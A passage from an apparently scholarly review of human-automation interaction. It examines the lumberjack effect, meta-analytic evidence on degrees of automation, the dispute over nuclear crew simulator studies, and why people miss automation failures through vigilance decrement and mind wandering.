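These experiments on checking all concern wrong advice, and the arrival of advice gives people an occasion to check it. The life-support students already knew from an alarm that something was wrong, and they knew from the diagnosis which readings to compare. When an aid fails silently, the overseer has no cue about when or where to look. This may be why explaining the two errors to Skitka's crews reduced only the commission errors. A person can remember to check the aid whenever a message appears, but no event reminds them to look for what it has missed.

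Silence and wrong advice also require different amounts of checking. In the first flight experiment, the aid issued 94 directives in 67 minutes, and a student who checked every one would have found six errors. Four of the six unannounced events were on the gauges and lasted only ten seconds each. To be sure of catching those four, a student would have had to look at the gauges about 400 times, while also watching the map.

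The students without an aid looked about this often and missed very little, but they found something to respond to every 40 seconds. A student with the aid who searched for unannounced events would have found one about every 11 minutes. A better aid would leave fewer of these events to find, but the search would take just as long. Even if only one gauge event had gone unannounced in the whole session, a student would have needed about 400 looks to be sure of finding it.

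## Does automating more of a task make failures harder to handle?

A designer who can't make a machine more reliable can still decide how much of the work to give it. A program might diagnose a fault and leave the repair to a person, or it might do the repair as well. According to the lumberjack effect, giving the machine more of the work makes person and machine perform better together while the automation works, but makes the person perform worse when it fails. Wickens, who developed the idea with several colleagues, summarizes it as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". He expects performance to drop most at the first failure.

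If the effect is real, it is still not automatically a reason to automate less, because a reliable machine rarely fails. Suppose two aids are equally reliable, and the more automated one gains something extra each time it works but loses something extra each time it fails. The more automated aid is the better choice if

reliability × extra gain > failure rate × extra loss

At 90% reliability, the less automated aid is the better choice only if the extra loss from a failure is more than nine times the extra gain from a success. At 99.9%, the extra loss must be more than 999 times the extra gain. A ratio that large is unlikely for a photocopier but quite possible for an aircraft, where a success may save the pilot a few seconds and a failure may kill everyone aboard. To use this rule, a designer needs to know how much worse failures become with more automation.

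Early experiments gave conflicting results, even on the direction of the effect. Some found the trade-off, some found no effect, and Endsley and Kiris argued in 1995 that intermediate levels of automation best kept people able to take over. In 2010, Wickens, Li and three colleagues published a small meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. Manzey and colleagues note that it introduced the idea of a degree of automation, which let researchers compare experiments that had automated quite different things.

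### From experiments to ranks

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a larger meta-analysis of 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Meta-analyses usually average effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is, but few of the original reports gave them, so the researchers used ranks instead.

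They first ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, giving manual work a rank of 0. Then they ranked the same conditions by outcome, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Finally, they averaged the taus, weighting every experiment equally, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

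To calculate tau, one takes every possible pair of conditions in an experiment. A pair agrees if the more automated condition has the better outcome, and disagrees if it has the worse one. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in outcome)

Tau is +1 if every step up in automation improves the outcome and −1 if every step makes it worse. If two conditions tie on the outcome, their pair adds nothing to the numerator and reduces the denominator.

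### One experiment scored by hand

One of the 18 was the first life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which some students accepted a wrong diagnosis. The 42 aided students formed three groups of 14, each with a different aid, and another 14 students had no aid. One aid only diagnosed the fault. Another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, each with six matched faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aided students had their aids in the middle three.

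| | Diagnoses | Diagnoses and recommends | Diagnoses and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to order the correct repair, aid working | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range, aid working | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Manual control of oxygen, last block compared with first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

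For routine performance, the students without an aid did worst, those with the two less automated aids tied, and those with the most automated aid did best. Four conditions make six pairs. The more automated condition did better in five of them, and the other pair tied. Tau is therefore 5/√(6 × 5), or +.91.

Only the three aided groups count toward return-to-manual performance, because the others had never stopped working by hand. The first two aided groups tied and the third did worst. The more automated group therefore did worse in two of the three pairs and tied in the other, so tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −.82. Both results match the values in the meta-analysis.

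Manzey and colleagues described the evidence for a heavy loss of skill as weak, despite the tau of −.82. They measured return-to-manual performance in three ways, and the group with the most automated aid did worse on only one of them, keeping the oxygen in range. That group diagnosed faults by hand as accurately as before, and all the groups got faster at it. Even on the oxygen measure, the difference appeared when the researchers compared that group with the other two combined. Tau records the direction of a difference but not its size, so a slight loss of skill can produce nearly as negative a tau as a complete one.

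The students had also used their aids for only two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that skills fade over months or years in real work, so their experiment may understate the loss.

In routine use, the third group ordered repairs seven or eight seconds sooner, even though all three aids gave the same diagnoses. Those students seem to have accepted the diagnoses more readily. On the most complex faults, where a full check meant trying out control actions as well as reading values, they completed fewer of the steps than the other groups did. Some of the benefit of the most automated aid therefore came from checking it less, which does no harm until the aid is wrong.

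### What the averages show

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

The four researchers considered the lumberjack effect fairly conclusively confirmed. That is reasonable for routine performance, where 12 of the 16 experiments had positive taus and only one had a negative tau. But some of those positive taus may be weak evidence about the degree of automation. Manual work counted as the lowest rank, so an experiment could have a positive tau if performance was better with automation than without it, even if more automation was no better than less.

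The evidence about failure is weaker. Of the nine experiments, five had negative taus for return-to-manual performance, two had taus of zero and two had positive taus. The p-value of .031 comes from a one-tailed test, which considers only the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .06. The test also treats the nine experiments as independent, although Endsley co-authored four of them, Lorenz two and Manzey two. If each team used similar tasks across its experiments, the nine provide less evidence than nine independent experiments would.

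The workload result is weaker than reported, because the published t statistic (−1.28 from 12 experiments) corresponds to a p-value of about .11, not .056. Automating more of a task presumably makes it easier in some cases, but two experiments found a strong increase in workload, perhaps because supervising a complex system can itself be work.

Ranking by significance could push the averages either way. A small experiment may miss a large loss and score 0, while a large one may detect a trivial loss and score −1. An experiment with only two degrees of automation can't score anything in between. The researchers acknowledged that this coarse coding might have made them underestimate the trends, but thought there was no other way to combine the data they had. Even if they were right, the average of −.34 has no practical unit. It can't be converted into seconds of delay, lost altitude or missed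 faults, so it can't be used as the "extra loss" in the rule for choosing between aids.

The participants are a further limitation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, noted that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and they still had questions about the ranking method. Of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance, only one used professionals, who were air traffic controllers, and its tau was zero. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, acknowledged that real operators were lacking and said that whether the effect applies to real work was an open question. By then the two sides were arguing over a simulator study of nuclear plant operators, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019).

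Two later meta-analyses address related questions, but neither repeats the 2014 comparison with more experiments on failure. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, combined studies of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change, and reported lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, examined how partly automated cars affect drivers' workload, where they look and what else they do.

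### A breakdown is not a missed fault

The average of −.34 measures return-to-manual performance, not how well people detect failures. In the last block of the life-support experiment, for example, the students knew they had no aid.

In the gauge experiments, people missed many failures only when they had other tasks to do. The 2014 researchers looked for a similar influence, but the number of tasks made no apparent difference to the lumberjack effect. This may be because other tasks take attention away from a gauge but matter less when a breakdown is obvious. With so few experiments, though, the researchers could easily have overlooked a real influence.

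The meta-analysis counted missed faults under situation awareness. That category combined direct tests of what people knew about the system with omission and commission errors, on the reasoning that someone who follows wrong advice has not realised it is wrong. The average of −.29 therefore does not measure detection either.

The life-support experiment shows how much this can obscure. The share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly among the three aids, and it was lowest with the most automated one. Yet the experiment's tau for situation awareness was −.71, which seems to suggest that people with more automated aids were more easily misled. The formula gives −.71 if the students without an aid rank first and all three aided groups tie, since three of the six pairs are then in opposite order and three are ties, which gives −3/√(6 × 3). That pattern fits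 the data on wrong diagnoses, since nearly all the unaided students identified the same fault correctly. If the researchers ranked the groups that way, the score reflects the harm of having any aid and does not measure the harm of having a more automated one.

### When the automation goes wrong without warning

Better evidence about unannounced failures comes from individual experiments. Li and colleagues had 36 trained participants move a simulated robotic arm, like those on the International Space Station, past an obstacle, in an experiment that Wickens described at NASA. Participants steered the arm entirely by hand, steered it along an orange line that marked the recommended path, or let an autopilot follow the line. They practiced for several hours and then completed six trials with correct guidance. On the seventh trial, the guidance used wrong coordinates, and the path led into a table.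 The warning that the arm was too close to a hazard also failed.

While the guidance was correct, participants were faster and more accurate with the line than by hand, and did best with the autopilot. On the seventh trial, both the line and the autopilot were wrong. The arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone most often with the autopilot, while participants did little worse with the line than by hand. This is a clear case of the lumberjack effect, and it involved noticing a failure.

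Part of the difference may have come from what happened when the person did nothing. With the autopilot, the arm went into the table, whereas a person following the line had to steer it there, and so had a hand on the controls and a reason to watch where the arm was going. Designers can't avoid this difference in practice, since an autopilot is meant to remove the need to act. But the result does not show that people with the autopilot were worse at recognising a bad path when they looked at one.

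Results are more mixed when the aid gives wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which ice formed on pilots' simulated aircraft. One aid told pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action. Rovira and colleagues found something similar in a simulated military command task, where wrong advice reduced the accuracy of decisions most when the aid picked out a single best option.

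These two results support the lumberjack effect more directly than most of the experiments behind the −.34 do, but neither contributed to the averages for return-to-manual performance or situation awareness. Although the meta-analysis includes both experiments, it mainly uses their data on how people performed while the aids were right.

The life-support students were about equally likely to accept a wrong diagnosis whichever aid they had, possibly because all three aids presented the same diagnosis and differed only in what happened afterwards. Checking the diagnosis meant opening the same readings in every case. In the icing experiment, the more automated aid changed the advice itself. A pilot who is told that the tail is icing still has to think through what that implies, and may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as it should, whereas a pilot who is given an instruction can carry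 it out without taking that step.

More automation does not always make people check less. According to Manzey and colleagues, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used a similar life-support simulation to compare an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People with the second aid did better after a complete breakdown, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The comparison was not entirely fair, since the veto gave them a fixed period to check, and practice effects were strong. But it suggests that people may use the time automation saves to supervise it, if the design leaves them that time.

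*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which participants in simulated air traffic control used either a less or a more automated aid for finding aircraft on course to come too close together. When the automation failed to resolve such a conflict, people with the less automated aid resolved it faster, which is the usual result. Griffiths and colleagues call this return-to-manual performance, but the participants were responding to individual conflicts that the automation had missed, so a slow response could reflect late noticing as well as slow handling.

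### Is there a point where the harm begins?

The 2014 researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine takes over some of the decisions about what to do. They based this on six of the 18 experiments, each of which compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose or carry out actions. For these six, they reported an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. Their explanation was that people remember a situation better if they have had to decide for themselves what to do about it.

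The figure of −.90 rests on only two experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. One is the life-support experiment (tau = −.82), and the other is an experiment on decision aids and sleep loss (tau = −1). Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch carried out both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. A smaller problem is that the six published taus behind the +.68 average about +.74.

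In the life-support experiment, the harm appeared only with the aid that carried out the actions, and only in the skill of carrying them out. It did not appear at the proposed boundary between analysing information and choosing actions. The first and second aids fall on either side of that boundary, but the groups using them tied, and both improved their manual control between the first block and the last. A simpler explanation that fits this result is that people who still did the work by hand got better with practice, while those who had stopped doing it did not.

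That leaves one experiment to support the boundary for return-to-manual performance. The evidence is stronger for wrong advice. The icing experiment and the command task both tested aids on each side of the boundary, and participants in both did worse with an aid that recommended actions. A designer might reasonably expect a wrong recommendation to do more harm than a wrong description, without expecting people to lose their manual skills at the same boundary.

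Researchers also draw different practical advice from these results. In 2012 Manzey and colleagues favoured a medium degree of automation as a compromise, and gave the aid that recommended actions as their example. Two years later, the meta-analysis put that kind of aid on the dangerous side of its boundary. It questioned whether any medium degree was best, because each increase in automation seemed to increase both the routine benefit and the harm from failures. It advised that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where their ability to take over matters. The life-support data give stronger support for involving people in carrying out actions than in choosing them.

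### Predicting the response to a rare failure

Designers could compare two designs without waiting for an accident if they could predict how people will respond to a failure. In 2017, Sebok and Wickens described three software tools they had helped develop for NASA to make such predictions. One evaluates aircraft flight-management systems, one simulates operators of a robotic arm, and one simulates astronauts handling several tasks at once on long missions.

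All three tools include a model of what people notice on their displays. In the simple version that Wickens presented, the chance that someone looks at a display depends on four things:

chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the display stands out, and effort is how far the eyes have to move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, and value is how important the display's task is. An autopilot that moves the arm smoothly and rarely fails lowers expectancy, so the simulated operator looks less often at the display that would reveal a wrong path. The model therefore produces the lumberjack effect without a separate rule for it.

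Sebok and Wickens compared each tool's output with evidence from people. Five raters used the flight-management tool to score three designs, and their scores ranked the designs in the order the developers had expected. This checked whether the tool agrees with expert opinion, but nobody measured how pilots responded to a failure.

The robotic-arm model came closer to a real test. Its predictions correlated at .97 with how people in the robotic-arm experiment responded to the failure. But the experiment had only three conditions: manual control, the line and the autopilot. With three points, two unrelated sets of numbers would show a positive correlation at least that strong about one time in 13.

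The third tool simulated people who operated the robotic arm while supervising the life-support system. At the end of the matching experiment, the aid that had been diagnosing faults unexpectedly gave no advice. Participants met this failure only once, and the tool had to predict its effect. Across four conditions, with or without advice and at higher or lower workload, predicted and actual times correlated at .99 for detecting faults and .88 for repairing them.

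Predicted times can correlate highly with real times and still be wrong. If a model predicted that every response would take twice as long as it did, its predictions would correlate perfectly with the real times. Such a model might be good enough for ranking two designs, but accurate times are needed to decide whether a pilot has time to recover, or whether the extra loss from a failure outweighs what the automation gains the rest of the time.

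## Do trained professionals show the same losses?

Most people in the experiments described so far were students who had learned the task that day. A licensed operator has worked with the same plant for years and may see at once that a diagnosis doesn't fit the readings. Operators also work in crews, so one person can catch what another misses, and they follow written procedures that tell them what to check and when.

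Professionals may also learn when their automation is likely to fail. In most laboratory experiments the failures come at random, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. An air traffic controller who has used a conflict detector for years might know that it does badly when aircraft are climbing, and watch those aircraft more closely.

Experience could also make the losses worse, because someone who has seen a system work for ten years has more reason to trust it than a student who has used it for half an hour. Partners and training don't always help either. Pairs of students in Skitka's research did no better than students working alone, and nearly all the pilots in the same research programme shut down an engine after a false fire message.

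Most studies of professionals have compared having an aid with having none. They suggest that pilots and controllers can miss problems they would have caught without the aid. Few studies have compared more automation with less, which is the comparison needed to test the lumberjack effect, and researchers have argued over those few for years.

### Pilots and controllers

In 1998 Singh, Molloy and three colleagues compared pilots with non-pilots and found complacency in both. In 2001 Galster and Parasuraman tested general-aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments alone. The pilots caught fewer engine malfunctions when they used a cockpit system that monitors the engines and alerts the crew than when they monitored the engines themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

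Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. An aid pointed out conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close together. When the aid worked, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than they did without it. In a second experiment, the aid missed one conflict, and controllers were better at detecting that conflict when they worked without the aid.

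That loss is uncertain. With 20 controllers, the difference had a p-value of .14, so a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in seven even if the aid made no difference. The 2014 meta-analysis therefore scored the study as zero. The condition with the unreliable aid also always came last, so practice could have hidden part of the loss, or fatigue could have added to it.

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements and found that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often. This fits the idea that they relied on the aid to find conflicts, though controllers who look less often may also differ in other ways.

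The icing experiment is one of the few to compare more automation with less among professionals. Commercial pilots flew a full-scope simulator, and wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the experiment among the four studies in the meta-analysis that had not used students, and concluded that the list offered little support for the lumberjack effect in complex work. But they took their scores from the meta-analysis, which had scored the pilots only on routine performance, so their list omitted the result most relevant to the dispute.

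The controllers' study was also on the list. The other two studies provide little evidence on whether trained professionals show the same losses. Both used military personnel, and in one study the tasks were outside their expertise. One had six participants in total, and the other had three for each level of automation.

### Nuclear crews with automated procedures

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts came from a series of nuclear simulator studies that began in 1997, which they listed in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). They then published *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, the most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect so far. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant, where a computerised system helped them carry out written procedures. Each crew worked once with no automation of the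 procedure and once with each of three increasing degrees of it.

Every run began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew, the computer or both opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the relief valves these controlled had shut. One relief valve always stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a block valve in its place. The relief system then had to operate twice more, first during a disturbance, such as a leak, and later when the reactor shut down automatically. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. The stuck valve and the disturbance changed from run to run.

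More automation did not significantly change how quickly or how well the crews responded, and it did not reduce their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with each degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

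### Five objections

In 2020 Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The most serious of their five objections was that the valve had stuck but the procedure system had made no errors. An aid designed to help people manage faults could easily improve how they handle one while the aid itself is working. They argued that a proper test would have required the procedure system to disappear, suggest a wrong step, or fail to report a critical state of the relief system to the crew.

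Jamieson and Skraaning have since pointed out that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, because the next step in the procedure required all the relief valves to be closed. It is reasonable to say that the automation failed the crew, but the failure was not silent, since a halted procedure gives people a reason to look for the cause. The study had no condition in which the system wrongly reported the valve as closed, which would have given the crew no such reason.

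Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study did not measure routine performance. This omission limits what the study can show about the trade-off, but it doesn't explain why no loss appeared.

Neither side seems to have raised an apparent inconsistency in how Jamieson and Skraaning classified the results. When they summarised what appears to be the same experiment in 2018, they entered its performance score under routine performance and left the column for failures blank. A year later they presented performance in the experiment as a response to failure. Dealing with a stuck valve during a test may be ordinary work for a nuclear crew. If so, the study is better evidence about routine performance than about responses to failure.

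Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each run, the operators rated how important eight plant readings had been and were scored on how often they agreed with experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. The measure may also partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that nobody has a fully validated measure of awareness for this kind of work, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures. The second point is fair, because the meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a loss of awareness. Both sides have therefore used weak measures, but this does not show that the crews knew more about the state of the plant when the procedure was more automated.

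The fourth objection was that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average change within a crew is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of those changes, so smaller losses would often be missed. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the original analysis may have been weak in this respect and added data from two more scenarios. They reported that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, but they still found none (p = .78 for response time and .70 for task performance). That percentage assumes an effect of a certain size, so a small loss remains possible, but a large one now looks unlikely in this kind of scenario.

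The crews reported more trouble with being "out of the loop", or cut off from what the system was doing, as the automation increased, which fitted the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the research question most directly. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that the operators might have been unfamiliar with the new system, disliked it, or picked up on what the experimenters expected. The ratings are a reason to keep looking for a loss in performance, but they don't establish one, because what professionals say about automation can differ a good deal from what they do with it, as it did for the pilots and the false fire message.

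Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument about the stuck valve led to a broader one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. A definition that counts only defects in the automation itself excludes many accidents. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines jet crashed near Amsterdam after a faulty altimeter indicated that it was almost on the ground and the automatic throttle cut engine power as it would for a landing. The throttle did what its designers intended, but no pilot would say that the automation had worked. If the definition includes any unexpected behaviour, however, researchers can no longer say what they are testing.

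Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three groups of failures:

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation loses a function | A programming error or a loss of power |
| Systemic | The automation runs, but something it depends on fails or it meets conditions it was not built for | A throttle acting on a false altitude |
| Interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people using it | A mode of operation that the crew cannot see |

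They put mistakes by people and organisations, such as accidentally switching a system off, in a separate category. They think experiments have concentrated on elementary failures, in which the automation suddenly stops working for no apparent reason, and have neglected systemic ones.

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published the article with fifteen commentaries, and several commentators wanted to divide up the subject differently. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to widen it to whole systems of people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, thought the concept of automation failure reaches its limits as the system's boundaries expand, and saw benefits in keeping several definitions. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation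 and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification and observed that operators care whether the automation does its job, whatever the cause of a failure. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argued that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how displays convey what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed but the result is unsafe.

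Mumaw's concern, the closest to the overseer's problem, is that Skraaning and Jamieson's scheme sorts failures by how they arise, even though a faulty sensor can produce an alarm, a halt or a believable wrong number. An overseer would probably respond very differently to each. Endsley, another respondent, objected that no evidence yet shows that people respond differently to the scheme's categories. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this and said they had begun simulator experiments on systemic failures.

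Endsley agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the stuck valve was a realistic automation failure, but largely supported the other four objections from Wickens and colleagues. Endsley also objected that every run contained a stuck valve, so the crews could hardly have been surprised after the first run. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the task had not become easy, because some crews never worked out that they should close the block valve, and others closed it late or not in every run.

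That reply addresses difficulty but not surprise. A crew may expect a valve to stick and still not know what to do about it. Only a crew's first run could test its response to a fault it had no reason to expect, and the eight first runs were spread over four conditions, an average of two per condition. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the first failure, where Wickens expects the largest drop.

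Some of Endsley's other criticisms were weaker. Endsley said the crews had no competing tasks, but they had to diagnose and manage other disturbances at the same time. Endsley also doubted the awareness result because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. But every crew worked in all four conditions, so the analysis compared each crew with itself, and overlapping intervals do not show that the difference was due to chance.

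The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that anyone who predicts an effect in complex work has to demonstrate it there. Endsley replied that the lumberjack effect is a claim about probabilities, so a few studies that fail to find it cannot refute it. Endsley also argued that the problem already appears in accidents involving experienced crews, and classed 58% of a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation as cases in which the crew was out of the loop or had lost situation awareness.

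The list is good evidence that professionals can lose track of what their automation is doing. But it leaves out the flights on which nothing went wrong and the accidents that automation prevented, so it is weak evidence that more automation makes such lapses more likely.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would use licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, as the nuclear study did, but would make the aid itself fail without any outward sign. For example, the procedure system could report that a relief valve had closed when it was still open, while another display showed the true state. Some crews would use a system that only reported valve positions, and others would use one that also carried out the procedure steps. The experimenters would measure how well each crew performed while the system worked, whether and when the crew noticed the false report, and how well they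 dealt with the valve afterwards.

The failure should come after a long period without any, and each crew should experience it only once. The same crew therefore couldn't be tested in every condition, so the experiment would need many more crews. Suppose 80% of crews notice the false report with the less automated system and 50% with the more automated one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 39 crews for each system, or 234 operators in total if each crew has three. Few research groups could recruit that many at once. But licensed operators train in simulators regularly, so several plants could each add one such failure to their existing sessions and pool the results over a few years.

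Some crews should also face a stuck valve that the system reports correctly. If more automation helped crews deal with the stuck valve but made them less likely to notice the false report, each side would have been right about the kind of failure it had in mind. If crews noticed the false report equally often with either system, and the study was large enough to rule out a serious loss, designers of such plants would have little reason to limit automation because of the lumberjack effect.

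## Why does detection get worse?

Several processes can make people worse at noticing an automated system's failures, and they work at different speeds. A pilot can stop paying attention to the engine gauges within seconds, but may take months to lose the skill of diagnosing an engine. The remedy depends on the process, because a rest break may help a tired pilot but won't help one who is out of practice.

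### Attention moves to manual work

In the gauge experiments, people missed many failures only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. The target drifts away at once if someone lets go of the joystick, but usually nothing happens if they ignore the gauges, because the routine corrects most of the faults. A busy person therefore tends to save attention by neglecting the gauges, and the more reliable the routine is, the less often this causes a visible problem.

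Eye tracking supports this account. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which people who missed failures had looked less at the automated task, just as the air traffic controllers who missed a conflict had looked less at their radar. Pilots can also stop monitoring the automation on real flights. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an Eastern Airlines jet that crashed in clear weather. The crew were concentrating on a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

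Where people look is not the only problem. In 1997, Duley and colleagues moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where people were already looking to steer, but detection did not recover. Merritt and colleagues cite a second attempt that also failed.

People can evidently look at a gauge without registering where the needle points. Some of the life-support students similarly opened every reading they needed and then reported one wrongly. Eye tracking can therefore show that someone has neglected a gauge, but not whether someone who looked at it took in the reading.

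Competition from other tasks cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people with nothing else to do also get worse.

### Attention fades during a watch

The classic evidence comes from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied the problem of radar operators missing faint signals during the Second World War. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in equal steps and occasionally took a double step. They missed more of the double steps as the two-hour watch went on, and much of the increase came in the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

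Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton found a similar decline in a driving simulator (*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, 2018). The car drove itself for 40 minutes while participants watched for hazards that its automation would not detect, such as a car stopped with its front end in their lane. They caught 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly and found the monitoring demanding and distressing.

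It is unclear why detection gets worse. Close watching may use up attention faster than people can restore it. Or motorway driving with automation may demand so little that drivers stop paying attention, a possibility McWilliams and Ward (2021) examined in their review *Underload on the Road*. Giving drivers more to do may help if they are underloaded, but overloaded drivers need less to watch.

A follow-up to the simulated drive, by the same team, gives some support to the overload theory. People caught fewer hazards when stopped cars appeared every two seconds than when they appeared every four. The theory also predicts that detection will decline faster during the drive at the quicker pace, but it did not do so significantly. People raised fewer false alarms as time went on, so they had become more reluctant to report anything, but they had also become worse at telling dangerous cars from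 safe ones.

Watching for stopped cars in a simulator is also unlike most driving. Each car was visible for about a third of a second, whereas people in the gauge experiments had ten seconds to spot a fault. This may explain why drivers with only the road to watch missed more than people with only the gauges to watch, who caught nearly everything. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used to study vigilance in driving.

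Studies on real roads are more realistic but harder to interpret. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four production cars, both by hand and with automation that controlled steering and speed. The drivers also had to press a button whenever a signal appeared. Their performance on this detection task fell more over time with the automation than without it, and the researchers concluded that the automation had increased the vigilance decrement.

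In a study published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, drivers who were new to this kind of automation responded to the signals more slowly, and missed more of them, than when they drove by hand. The researchers interpreted this in the opposite way, as a sign that the drivers were paying more attention to the road and had less to spare for the signals. Recordings of brain activity supported this interpretation. Both interpretations are plausible, because either fatigue or absorbing traffic could make a driver slow to press the button. Neither study's detection task measured whether drivers noticed mistakes by the car.

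There is better evidence that automation adds to the decline. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024) reports a comparison of the two by the same three researchers who conducted the 2018 simulator study.

People may catch a smaller share of failures when a machine is more reliable because the failures are rarer. Gouraud and colleagues report that Manly and colleagues found a strong correlation between how often a signal appeared and how often people detected it. The length of the watch can't explain the difference, since it is the same for more and less reliable machines.

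In the 1993 gauge experiment, people did much worse when reliability was constant than when it changed. Rarity and fatigue can't explain this difference, since both groups worked equally long and encountered failures equally often on average. It must have come from what people had learned about the routine, or from the changes themselves.

### Thoughts wander

A person who isn't watching the automation may be thinking about something else. In the studies that Gouraud and colleagues reviewed, people spent between 24% and 60% of their time on thoughts unrelated to what they were doing. Their minds wandered more during long, easy or monotonous tasks, and supervising reliable automation is often all three.

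Casner and Schooler put pilots in a simulator and asked them at set times during the approach to landing what they were thinking about. When the pilots did not need to interact with the system, they were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters if there was more automation. They often did not use this free time to plan the rest of the flight, although designers may hope that pilots will.

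The experiment shows that automation can free people's attention without their using it to supervise the automation. It doesn't show how many failures they miss as a result, although Gouraud and colleagues say that mind wandering led pilots to forget position reports they were supposed to make. It is also unclear whether pilots' minds wander because they have decided that the autopilot needs no watching, or whether they stop watching because their minds have wandered. Gouraud and colleagues thought either order possible and called for more data.

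Incident reports can't settle the question either. In an analysis of NASA's database of aviation incidents, 77% of the incidents in which investigators suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. But the people who classified these incidents knew that the crew had missed something, so they may have counted the missed problem as evidence of both over-reliance and poor vigilance, whatever the crew was thinking about at the time.

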